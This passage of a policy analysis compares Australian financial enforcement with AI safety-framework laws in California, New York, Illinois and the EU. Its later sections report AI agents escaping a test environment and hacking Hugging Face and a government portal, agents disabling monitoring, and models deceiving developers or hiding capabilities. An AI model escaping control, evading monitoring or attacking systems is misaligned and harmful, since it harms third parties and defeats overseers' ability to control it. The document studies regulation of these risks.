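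Going to court does not always cost a company more than paying a notice. Hudson Global Resources was prosecuted and fined $270,000 for failing to file accounts for three consecutive years. That is $90,000 per year, less than half of what each Canva company faced for one missing year. But Hudson also received a criminal conviction, which cannot result from a paid notice.

### Do the penalties deter?

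Penalty totals are ambiguous evidence of deterrence. They may rise because ASIC catches more wrongdoing, courts punish it more severely, or wrongdoing becomes more common. They would eventually fall to zero if deterrence worked perfectly, but also if ASIC stopped suing.

Martin (2026), in *ASIC posts record $830m in penalties in strongest enforcement year yet*, notes that courts recently penalised three major banks for similar failures in financial hardship cases in less than a year: $40 million for ANZ, $15.5 million for NAB and $26 million for Westpac. Cases take years, so all three probably broke the law before a court had penalised any of them. The penalties therefore don't show whether banks learn from one another. A better test would be whether banks now answer hardship requests on time.

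The severity of a penalty also depends on the size of the firm. Prihartono reports that the Cbus penalty was larger than its trustee's annual revenue. Although it was less than a tenth of ANZ's combined penalty, it may have affected the trustee much more severely than ANZ's penalty affected the bank.

Contracts for difference are a useful comparison because ASIC used other tools in the same market. In 2021 it imposed conditions on how firms could sell them to ordinary investors, which it says reduced the risk of serious harm. A later review of the industry led to refunds of nearly $40 million to more than 38,000 investors and, according to ASIC, substantial improvements in compliance. The conditions and the review both came before the Union Standard penalties, but firms already knew about the court case, which may have influenced them. In the 2024 financial year, 68% of ordinary investors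 in these products lost money, but this figure does not measure compliance because investors can lose money on such risky products even when sellers obey the law.

ASIC's work on late accounts comes closer to measuring compliance. In 2025 it contacted 217 companies and found that 151 had not complied. But it had used data to pick out likely offenders, so the 70% failure rate cannot be applied to companies in general. ASIC could test whether the notices work by comparing the share of all companies that filed on time before and after it began issuing them. Measuring compliance with the general duty would be much harder. Someone would have to inspect a random sample of licensees every few years, including firms that had reported nothing wrong, and judge their systems by the same standard each time.

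## Laws that make AI developers follow their own safety frameworks

Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A safety framework is a document in which a developer states how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic and OpenAI, two American developers, published the first ones voluntarily in 2023. A framework-adherence law makes such commitments legally binding. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union achieves a comparable result in a different way. Sums in this section are in US dollars unless marked otherwise.

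### How California's law works

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is usually known by its bill number, SB 53. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall only on a "large frontier developer", which, together with its affiliates, must also have had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

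A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches one, its use of outside assessors, and the risks from models it uses only internally. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

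SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach to each listed subject and then follow that description, but it sets no standard for how safe a model must be. One developer could promise to test every model for a month and another for a day, and each would break the law only by falling short of its own promise. This spares legislators from writing technical rules that might soon be out of date. But it also exposes a cautious company that promises a lot to more legal risk than a careless one that promises little.

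A company can also change its promises. It must review the framework at least once a year, and when it makes a material change it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The statute sets no standard for the justification, and nobody has to approve the change. Within those 30 days, a company could relax a rule and release a model before telling the public. A court would have to decide whether the old version still bound the company until the new one was published.

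### False statements, incidents and penalties

SB 53 separately forbids large frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their frameworks. It also forbids all frontier developers from making such statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Neither ban applies to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

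The good-faith exception covers only statements, not the duty to comply with the framework. Suppose a company honestly misreads its framework, skips a required test and announces that it has complied. If the misreading was reasonable, the exception may protect the announcement, but not the failure to run the test.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. An incident without such harm can qualify if the model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk,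 outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour. A California Legislature analysis of the final amendments records that legislators had narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

The public sees little of the reporting required by California's SB 53. The act exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments from the state's public records law. Large developers send these summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised annual report. The act also protects employees who work on safety risks if they report violations, because outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company ran the tests it promised.

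A large frontier developer that breaks its framework, makes a forbidden statement, or fails to publish a required document or report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. Only the state's Attorney General may sue for the penalty. The statute does not define what counts as one violation, so if a company skips a promised test on five models, a court could count one violation or five. The penalty section covers only large developers, so a smaller one that misleads the public about its models breaks the Act but does not face this penalty.

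### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) became law in December 2025. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed amendments in March 2026 that she had negotiated with legislators. The Act covers frontier models developed, deployed or operating in New York.

The amendments brought New York's RAISE Act much closer to California's SB 53. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, they replaced a test based on computing power with California's $500 million revenue test for large developers, and cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for any later one. New York still has the stricter reporting deadline, requiring developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one occurred. The firm's earlier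 *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that the Act sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and that private citizens cannot sue under it.

Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the California, New York and Illinois laws share a core template. Illinois makes an important addition by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says neither California nor New York has an equivalent. The audit gives Illinois regular evidence that does not depend on an incident or a whistleblower, although the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

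California regulates AI auditors but does not yet require AI developers to be audited. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. They require AI auditors to register, forbid them to audit their own earlier work or companies in which they have an interest, and create a voluntary class of state-recognised verifiers. An audit may help a developer reduce its liability for harm. Newsom then ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year and to consider placing verifiers inside AI companies.

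### The European route

The EU's AI Act puts the main duties in the legislation itself. Under Article 55, a provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must test the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model adequately secure. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

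In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that explains how a company can meet these duties. A company that signs the safety chapter commits to writing a safety and security framework, giving it to the Commission's AI Office and implementing it. It has to publish a summary only where that is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The code also sets deadlines for first reports of serious incidents, from two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still meet the duties in Article 55 and show by other adequate means that it does.

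Rewriting a framework therefore protects a company less in Europe than in California. A company that removes a safeguard from its framework no longer breaks its own promise by omitting it, but the European Commission can still ask whether the company mitigated the risk as the AI Act requires.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these providers without first going to court, though a company can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. In California, the same company would face at most $1 million for one violation, which is about half an hour of its turnover.

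| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties apply from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Main developers covered | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Same revenue test | Same revenue test | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
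| Source of the safety standard | Mainly the developer's framework | Mainly the developer's framework | Mainly the developer's framework | The Act, with a voluntary code on how to comply |
| Compulsory annual audit | No | No | Yes | No, though the code expects outside testing in many cases |
| Who acts on a breach | Attorney General, through a court | Attorney General, through a court | Attorney General, through a court | European Commission |
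| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

### What the frameworks promise

The state laws are only as precise as the safety frameworks they enforce. Some commitments in those frameworks are factual, meaning that an outsider with the company's records could check them without judging quality. Others are evaluative, like Australia's general duty. Companies revise their frameworks often, so the date of each example matters.

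The August 2025 framework of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, included criteria for releasing a model that, unusually, an auditor could check from test results. One was that the model should answer fewer than one in 20 of a set of restricted questions, such as requests for help with weapons. Another was that it should give dishonest answers less than half the time on a published test called MASK. But a model that lied 49% of the time would have met the second criterion, so even a clear commitment can set a very low standard.

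Whether a developer met a deadline is also a question of fact. Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished one round of testing three days later than its framework allowed, and said this had posed little risk. Under SB 53, a lapse like that would be easy to prove but hardly worth a lawsuit.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework relied more on judgment. Before releasing a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field, the company had to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Two competent engineers could study the same safeguards and disagree about whether they were sufficient. The framework also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI first had to confirm that the risk had really changed. It would also have to judge whether the competitor's safeguards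 were comparable.

Some evaluative commitments specify who makes the evaluation. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind said it would make certain high-risk models generally available only after an internal governance body had found the safety case adequate. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. A court could read this commitment as a promise that the safety case will be adequate, or only that the body will find it adequate. On the second reading, the company complies whenever the body meets and approves the release, even if the body's reasoning is poor. The Attorney General would then need to show that the approval was a sham or never took place. Companies have an obvious reason to prefer this wording, but it's also true that somebody has to make the decision before the release, and no regulator is there to do it.

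A commitment may be partly factual and partly evaluative. "We will test each new model for cyber capabilities before release" sounds factual, but a company might run a test too weak to find anything. The Attorney General would then have to argue that such a weak test does not count as testing the model.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came less than six weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. As a precaution, it treated the model as having High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that its own framework required at that level. These safeguards protect against a model acting against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving the developer or hiding what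 it can do.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53, Fortune reported. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that OpenAI had meant to require those safeguards only for models with both High cyber capability and "long-range autonomy", the ability to pursue a goal independently over a long period. Its tests and internal experts had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. However, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect ones.

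The dispute is mostly about whether OpenAI's framework required the safeguards, rather than the factual question of whether OpenAI had put them in place. A judge would first have to interpret a sentence that OpenAI wrote and could have written more clearly. On the Midas Project's reading, the High rating was enough to require the safeguards. On OpenAI's reading, the judge would also have to decide whether indirect tests were an acceptable way to rule out long-range autonomy, which would probably require expert evidence. SB 53 does not specify whether an ambiguous framework should be read for or against the developer. There is a good argument for reading it against the developer, because developers could otherwise benefit from vague drafting, but a court may hesitate to impose a penalty based on a sentence with two reasonable meanings.

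The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No lawsuit or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed. Without one, other developers cannot tell which reading of such a sentence is legally safe.

### California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack

A much more serious incident followed in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states were demanding answers from OpenAI. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the start of October, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General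 Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

When OpenAI wanted to restructure itself in 2025, Bonta negotiated concessions that he said would ensure the company prioritised safety (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). He took OpenAI to court on 16 November 2026.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it had strict controls. It says OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI had also admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though International Business Times UK's *California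 Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are self-reported cases, not confirmed cyberattacks.

According to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. The company said it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. In its complaint, however, California accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages.

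The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is close to what SB 53 prohibits. But the state's two claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, and Bonta did not bring a separate claim under SB 53. California's Unfair Competition Law, a much older and broader statute, bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Because "unlawful" can include breaches of other statutes, a breach of SB 53 might still play a part in the case.

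Bonta may have chosen the older laws because of their remedies. Under them, he can ask a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits. SB 53's penalty section does not mention court orders to change a company's conduct. He is also seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so he would have to prove 400 violations against a defendant to reach the $1 million that SB 53 allows for a single violation.

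SB 53 may also not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack as a critical safety incident. No injuries have been reported and the damage seems to have been far below $1 billion, so the duty to report may have depended on whether the agents' deception met the remaining test. OpenAI has itself asked for a wider law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal that developers should have to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That describes much of what happened at Hugging Face.

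Four non-profit groups filed a separate case in November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI's business. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies have no reliable way to control their models and asks for court orders to stop the harm. Private groups cannot seek penalties under SB 53. They can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property because of the conduct, and the companies are likely to dispute that these groups have.

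No court had ruled on either case by late November. SB 53 appears to have led to no judgments, penalties or settlements in its first year, and the Commission appears to have publicly imposed no fines under its new powers. The New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect. One year is too short to conclude much, since even a straightforward investigation can take longer.

### Could federal law override the states?

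President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, days before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, according to the National Law Review. The order required the Justice Department to set up a team to challenge state AI laws in court. That month, the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025) announced that Bonta had joined 23 other attorneys general in opposing a suggestion that the Federal Communications Commission might override such laws.

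An executive order cannot repeal a state statute such as SB 53, so the federal government would need an Act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling to displace it. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and it lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that in late September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies met Trump to endorse a federal approach based on self-regulation. A voluntary arrangement would not displace state law either, but it may make Congress less inclined to write a binding national standard.

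The older laws behind California's suit might also survive a federal law that overrode only AI-specific rules. A ban on misleading the public applies to every kind of business, so such a law would probably leave it in place. The federal law would be much more likely to remove the duty to comply with a published framework.

### Australian firms that use AI

Australia has no law requiring AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing legislation, which for financial firms includes the general duty. A bank that uses AI to assess loans or answer complaints owes that duty just as it would if its staff did the work.

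ASIC set out this position in its October 2024 report *Beware the gap*, which covered 624 uses of AI, some still in development, at 23 licensed firms. ASIC told licensees to consider whether AI could stop them from meeting the general duty, for instance if a biased or unexplainable model treated some customers unfairly. Nearly half the firms had no policy that dealt with fairness or bias. ASIC was also concerned that some firms were adopting AI faster than they were updating their controls.

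The general duty falls on the licensed firm, even if it bought the model from another company. If a bank's lending model wrongly rejects applicants, ASIC can ask how the bank checked the model before using it and how it responded to complaints. ASIC cannot use the general duty against the company that built the model unless that company also holds a licence. Because the standard comes from the statute, a bank cannot lower it by rewriting its AI policy.

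## Which lessons apply to AI framework laws

Hayne wrote about banks, not AI developers, so any lesson for framework-adherence laws is an inference from his reasoning. Some of that reasoning transfers well. The main difficulty is that Australia's Parliament wrote the general duty, while each AI developer writes the safety framework it must follow. Sums in this section are again in US dollars.

### Penalties that a developer would notice

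Until March 2019, an Australian court could declare that a bank had breached the general duty but could not penalise it. California avoided that mistake in section 22757.15 of its Business and Professions Code, which makes a large developer liable to a civil penalty if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The Attorney General does not have to prove a false statement or any harm.

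SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is less impressive. The law's heavier duties start at annual revenue of $500 million, according to Mondaq's *Charting The Future Of AI Governance*. For a developer at that threshold, the maximum is 0.2% of revenue. That is 20 times the share that the insurer AAI paid (about 0.01% of its premiums from the policy concerned). The share falls as revenue grows, to the same as AAI's at $10 billion and half that at $20 billion.

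This comparison is a little unfair to California, because AAI's percentage leaves out the insurer's other income and a court could find a developer committed several violations. But the leading developers have a lot of money. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state's AI industry attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI.

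The maximum penalty is also small compared with what a developer might gain by skipping a test. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about $55 million a day. If a new model would raise that by 2%, the company would lose about $1.1 million in revenue for each day of delay, which is more than the maximum penalty for releasing the model untested.

California's older laws do not necessarily produce a larger penalty. Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to International Business Times UK. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 losses of control, and held both OpenAI companies liable for all of them, the total would be $400,000. He might persuade the court to count violations differently. He is also asking for OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct, which could be a much larger sum.

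### Promising less

A larger penalty would give a developer more reason to weaken its framework. Suppose a company with revenue of $20 billion sees a one-in-ten chance each year of breaking a demanding promise and paying the maximum penalty. In California the expected cost is $100,000 a year, which is hardly enough to justify rewriting the framework. If the maximum were 3% of revenue, as it can be in Europe, the expected cost would be $60 million a year, and the company's lawyers would probably want to replace "we will test" with "we intend to test".

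When Parliament added a penalty to the general duty in section 912A, Australian banks could improve their systems or risk the penalty, but they could not soften the duty the way an AI company can soften its own framework. The European fine is safer than a Californian one of the same size would be, because the AI Act still requires a company to mitigate the risk after it has softened its framework.

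Publicity may restrain developers somewhat. A company that weakens its framework has to publish the new version with a justification, and customers or staff may object. Albergotti (2025), in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, reported Anthropic's view that SB 53 would simply formalise what it and other AI companies already did. Anthropic also argued that without such a law, companies might be tempted to put growth ahead of safety. That argument is good if companies keep the promises they made voluntarily, but a company that feels the same temptation under the law can comply by promising less.

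A regulator can make weak promises more embarrassing by comparing companies publicly. In 2018 ASIC published a comparison of the ten largest credit card providers, naming those that had changed their practices and those that had not. Hughes thought this motivated firms more than anything else, though he gave no measurements. A similar annual comparison of AI frameworks would take little work, since SB 53 already makes them public, and it would show which companies promised less than their rivals without penalising those that promised more.

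### Payments that leave the question open

Recommendation 6.2 advised ASIC against using infringement notices for rules that require an evaluative judgment. AI frameworks contain many such commitments, for example that safeguards will be "adequate" or will "sufficiently minimize" a risk. SB 53 has no infringement notices, and only a court can impose its penalty, so a developer cannot end an allegation by paying a notice, as AAI did. But the Attorney General can settle before a judge rules. If he accepts a small sum over allegedly inadequate safeguards, other developers will learn as little about what the law requires as AAI's competitors did.

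Still, they would learn less from a judgment than they would in Australia. Every Australian licensee owes the general duty in the same words, so a ruling against one bank guides the rest. A court ruling on "adequate" in one developer's framework would be interpreting a sentence that perhaps no other company has used, and that the developer may have deleted by then. Only a handful of developers are large enough to owe the main duties, so there will be few cases of any kind. Even with one text and far more firms, Australian judges have not conclusively settled in nearly four decades whether "efficiently, honestly and fairly" is one standard or three.

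Rulings on the wording of California's statute would be more widely useful, because every large developer needs to know when a new version of a framework takes effect and when a statement about compliance is misleading. New York and Illinois have similar laws, so judges there might follow those rulings.

Hayne also advised that notices work well for simple administrative failings, but SB 53 has no equivalent. If a developer publishes its framework a week late, the Attorney General can write a letter or file a lawsuit, but cannot impose a modest fixed penalty. A policy analyst for Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, complained that the bill "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm", as Albergotti reports. That is a fair objection to suing over a late document, but a much weaker one to penalizing a developer for releasing a model without a promised test, since the test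 is meant to find the danger before it causes harm.

### What a settlement should admit

Hayne wanted firms that settled to acknowledge specific breaches, because many had admitted only that ASIC had "concerns". ASIC's later agreed penalties showed that a regulator can settle and still get admissions. SB 53 neither requires nor forbids admissions in settlements.

The statute may even encourage the Attorney General to settle without them. Its penalty section does not mention court orders to change a company's conduct, so a developer can offer him a new testing programme that he might not obtain by winning at trial. ASIC was in a similar position when it accepted undertakings over the general duty. The Financial Services Royal Commission expected ASIC to need fewer undertakings once courts could strip firms of their profits and ASIC could order firms to repay customers. Bonta's suit under the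 older laws gives him some of the same leverage.

The public would also learn what happened from admissions. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, Myrow (2026) reported that Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, thinks a judge in the case could order better monitoring of AI agents. Ho also thinks discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of the incident. Myrow added that the public may not see that evidence if the parties settle before trial. An agreed statement of facts, like the one in the FIIG case, would still make much of it public.

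A developer may refuse to admit anything because it faces claims in many places. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users, according to the Associated Press, and 15 had demanded answers about Hugging Face. An admission in California might help some of those states, so the company could prefer a trial. Bonta would then have to weigh the value of an admission against the years a trial might take. He could make an admission easier to give by keeping it narrow, such as "We released this model on this date without this test." That is specific enough to be useful and reveals nothing that would help a hacker.

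### Independence and information

Hayne wanted the people who decide whether to sue to have no continuing relationship with the firms. California already has much of this separation, because the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and the Attorney General sues.

The state as a whole still faces some pressure. The Los Angeles Times reported that investment in AI had helped turn California's budget deficit into a surplus, and Albergotti asked how far legislators could go before "the state's biggest source of tax revenue begins to flee". Bonta nevertheless sued one of the state's most valuable companies within four months of the Hugging Face attack. Finding out what happened seems to be a bigger problem for him than this pressure.

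ASIC licenses the firms it regulates, receives their breach reports and has placed its own staff inside the largest banks. Bonta relies on subpoenas and what companies or their employees tell him. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted 80 losses of control to his office, more than it had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, but the state said the company had otherwise provided little information. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the office several times. Both accounts could be true, since a company can give many briefings without answering the most important question.

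Bonta's office has tried to build its expertise. In 2025 it planned to hire an AI specialist and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). Such people can interpret a company's test records, but only if someone knows the records exist and asks for them.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have partly remedied the state's limited knowledge of AI developers by requiring annual third-party audits of whether they followed their own safety protocols, according to a California Assembly analysis. The final law left the audits out, though Illinois has since adopted them. Hayne's advice to keep supervisors away from decisions about suing may be premature for AI developers. It made sense for ASIC, whose supervisors knew the banks well and were perhaps too close to them. No official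 in California has comparable knowledge of AI developers, so the state needs to acquire some before it worries much about separating the two roles.

### Incident reports as evidence

Hayne expected the firm's own breach report to be the first document in evidence in many ASIC cases. A developer's incident report could serve the same purpose. According to Goodwin (2025), the report must explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, describe the event briefly in plain terms, and state whether it involved internal use of a model. The Attorney General could use the report to decide which documents to demand.

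The Australian duty, however, is to report breaches of the law, while California's is to report dangerous events. A developer that skips a test has nothing to report if no dangerous event follows. Even some alarming events may fall outside California's definition. According to Myrow's description of the complaint, an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government health statistics portal in June 2026. If nobody was hurt, OpenAI may not have had to report the hack, for the same reason as with the Hugging Face attack.

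Much of what the public knows about AI incidents comes from voluntary disclosure, and the suit against OpenAI may discourage it. NPR reported that Bonta drew on incidents OpenAI had chosen to disclose. According to the Associated Press, he also cited OpenAI's report that agents used inside the company could disable monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at another company might reasonably advise against publishing such research.

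Hughes answered similar fears in Australia by saying that the law required firms to report and that ASIC gave credit for co-operation. A reporting requirement does not help with research that no law requires. Credit for co-operation might, if Bonta asked for a lower penalty because OpenAI had been open and publicly gave that as his reason. He could also reserve his harshest treatment for companies that knew of a problem and hid it.

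### Acting before the harm

Courts usually act after the damage is done. Justice Derrington ruled against NAB in 2022 over fees it had begun overcharging in 2007, and penalised FIIG nearly three years after hackers took its data. NAB could repay its customers, but a developer cannot undo an attack that kills 50 people. A possible $1 million penalty would add almost nothing to the developer's other reasons for preventing such an attack.

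Framework-adherence laws have an advantage here, because a company breaks its promise when it releases the model without the promised test, whether or not anyone is hurt. If the Attorney General learns of the breach quickly, he may be able to act before any harm occurs. Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, made a similar attempt when he asked a court to halt OpenAI's frontier work temporarily unless outsiders supervised it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. But a judge hearing such a request has to assess disputed technical evidence quickly, and may understandably be reluctant to halt a company's main business.

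ASIC had more ways to act early than SB 53 provides. It could suspend a licence, as it did with Union Standard, and since 2019 it has been able to restrict a product likely to cause significant harm to consumers. Hughes said this power let ASIC respond without waiting for legislation, though it first had to consult the affected firms. SB 53 does not require a licence to develop a model and gives no official a comparable power to restrict one.

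In this respect, regulating severe AI risk has more in common with APRA's work than with ASIC's. APRA's chair thought frequent enforcement action would be a sign of poor supervision. That was a weak defence when pension funds overcharged their members, but it makes sense for a bank collapse. APRA can inspect a bank and make it hold more capital before it gets into trouble. The lesson from APRA's own review is that such powers do little good if the supervisor is too reluctant to use them.

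### A skipped test and a disputed judgment

A hypothetical case shows how these points interact. Alder, a developer with annual revenue of $2 billion, promises in its framework that outside biologists will spend ten days before each release testing whether the model helps an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. It also promises to release a model only if its safeguards are adequate.

When a competitor announces a better model, Alder releases its own model without the biologists' test and says on its website that it followed its framework. Its safety committee had judged the safeguards adequate because they blocked 940 of 1,000 dangerous requests in an automated trial. Nobody is hurt, so there is no incident report, but an employee tells the Attorney General.

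The Attorney General can easily prove that Alder skipped the test, using the framework, the release date and the biologists' confirmation that Alder never engaged them. Alder's best defence is that it had already changed the rule. Three weeks after the release, it publishes a new framework that requires only an automated trial, and says it adopted this version internally the day before the release. The publication falls within SB 53's deadline for publishing a change, so the judge would have to decide which version applied on the day of the release. The Attorney General can reply that the website statement was misleading in any case, because readers had seen only the old version. If he proves both violations, Alder faces a penalty of at most $2 million, or 0.1% of its revenue.

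The dispute over adequacy is much harder. The state's expert points out that 60 dangerous requests got through. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, a person who tried 12 times would have a 52% chance of getting at least one answer. Alder's expert replies that the company suspends accounts after repeated attempts and that most of the 60 answers lacked an essential step. The judge has no agreed benchmark for deciding who is right. ASIC lost to Commonwealth Bank because it pointed to many errors without saying what the bank should have done, and the Attorney General could lose this claim for the same reason.

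His best argument is that the missing step was the biologists' test, without which the committee could not know how much harm the 60 answers might do. This strengthens the adequacy claim but also makes it less necessary, because it now relies on the same failure as the first claim. A judge might decline to penalise Alder twice for that failure, as Derrington declined to hold NAB liable several times for the same conduct.

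Alder offers $750,000 and a promise to use the biologists for its next three models, as long as it doesn't have to admit anything. The offer is tempting because the state might not be able to get the promise through SB 53 alone. Hayne would have the Attorney General decide what he wants before considering what Alder is willing to give. The Attorney General might ask Alder to admit that it released the model without the promised test and misled the public, to agree to a published statement of what its committee knew, and to pay $1.5 million. In return, he could drop the adequacy claim.

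That would be a reasonable settlement if the evidence on adequacy were evenly balanced, although nobody would learn what "adequate" means. It would be a poor one if the committee's records showed that it had ignored an engineer's warning that the 60 answers were dangerous. The case would then resemble NAB's after the bank knew it was overcharging, and the Attorney General should take the adequacy claim to trial.

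If Alder refuses, the trial might take two years. The state would probably win on the website statement, and on the test if the judge applied the old framework, but it could easily lose on adequacy. By then Alder may have retired the model and rewritten its framework to require only safeguards that its committee "considers appropriate", so even a clear ruling on the old wording would have limited value.

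### Should regulators co-operate first?

California began with persuasion. In September 2025, after deaths that families had linked to ChatGPT, Bonta let OpenAI decide how to make the product safer: "We leave it to them for the how" (The San Francisco Standard, *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety*, 2025). Later that month, he said he was "encouraged" by a conversation with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Bloomberg, *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms*, 2025). He had also warned of fines and even prosecution if children remained at risk, so his approach was close to what Ayres and Braithwaite recommended.

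There are good reasons to start this way in a young field. Developers know far more than officials about their models, and experts have not agreed on how to test for some of the dangers. An early lawsuit may commit everyone to methods that soon look foolish. Albergotti reported that OpenAI warned legislators SB 53 could become the "CEQA of AI innovation". CEQA is California's 1970 environmental review law, which Albergotti blamed for long and expensive legal battles. OpenAI also says that every major AI laboratory has identified the problem behind the Hugging Face attack. If so, penalising one company may achieve less than having all of them share what they know.

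Hayne would probably have separated the uncertain questions from the simple ones. Experts disagree about whether safeguards are adequate because the field is new, but that does not excuse a company for skipping a test it designed and promised to run. He also would not have held back because a problem affected the whole industry, which he thought was a possible reason to sue even when the regulator might lose. He would have allowed the Attorney General to keep talking to the company, since he regarded litigation as "never more than a step towards some other end". But he wanted every form of enforcement to remain under consideration until the public interest plainly ruled out going to court.

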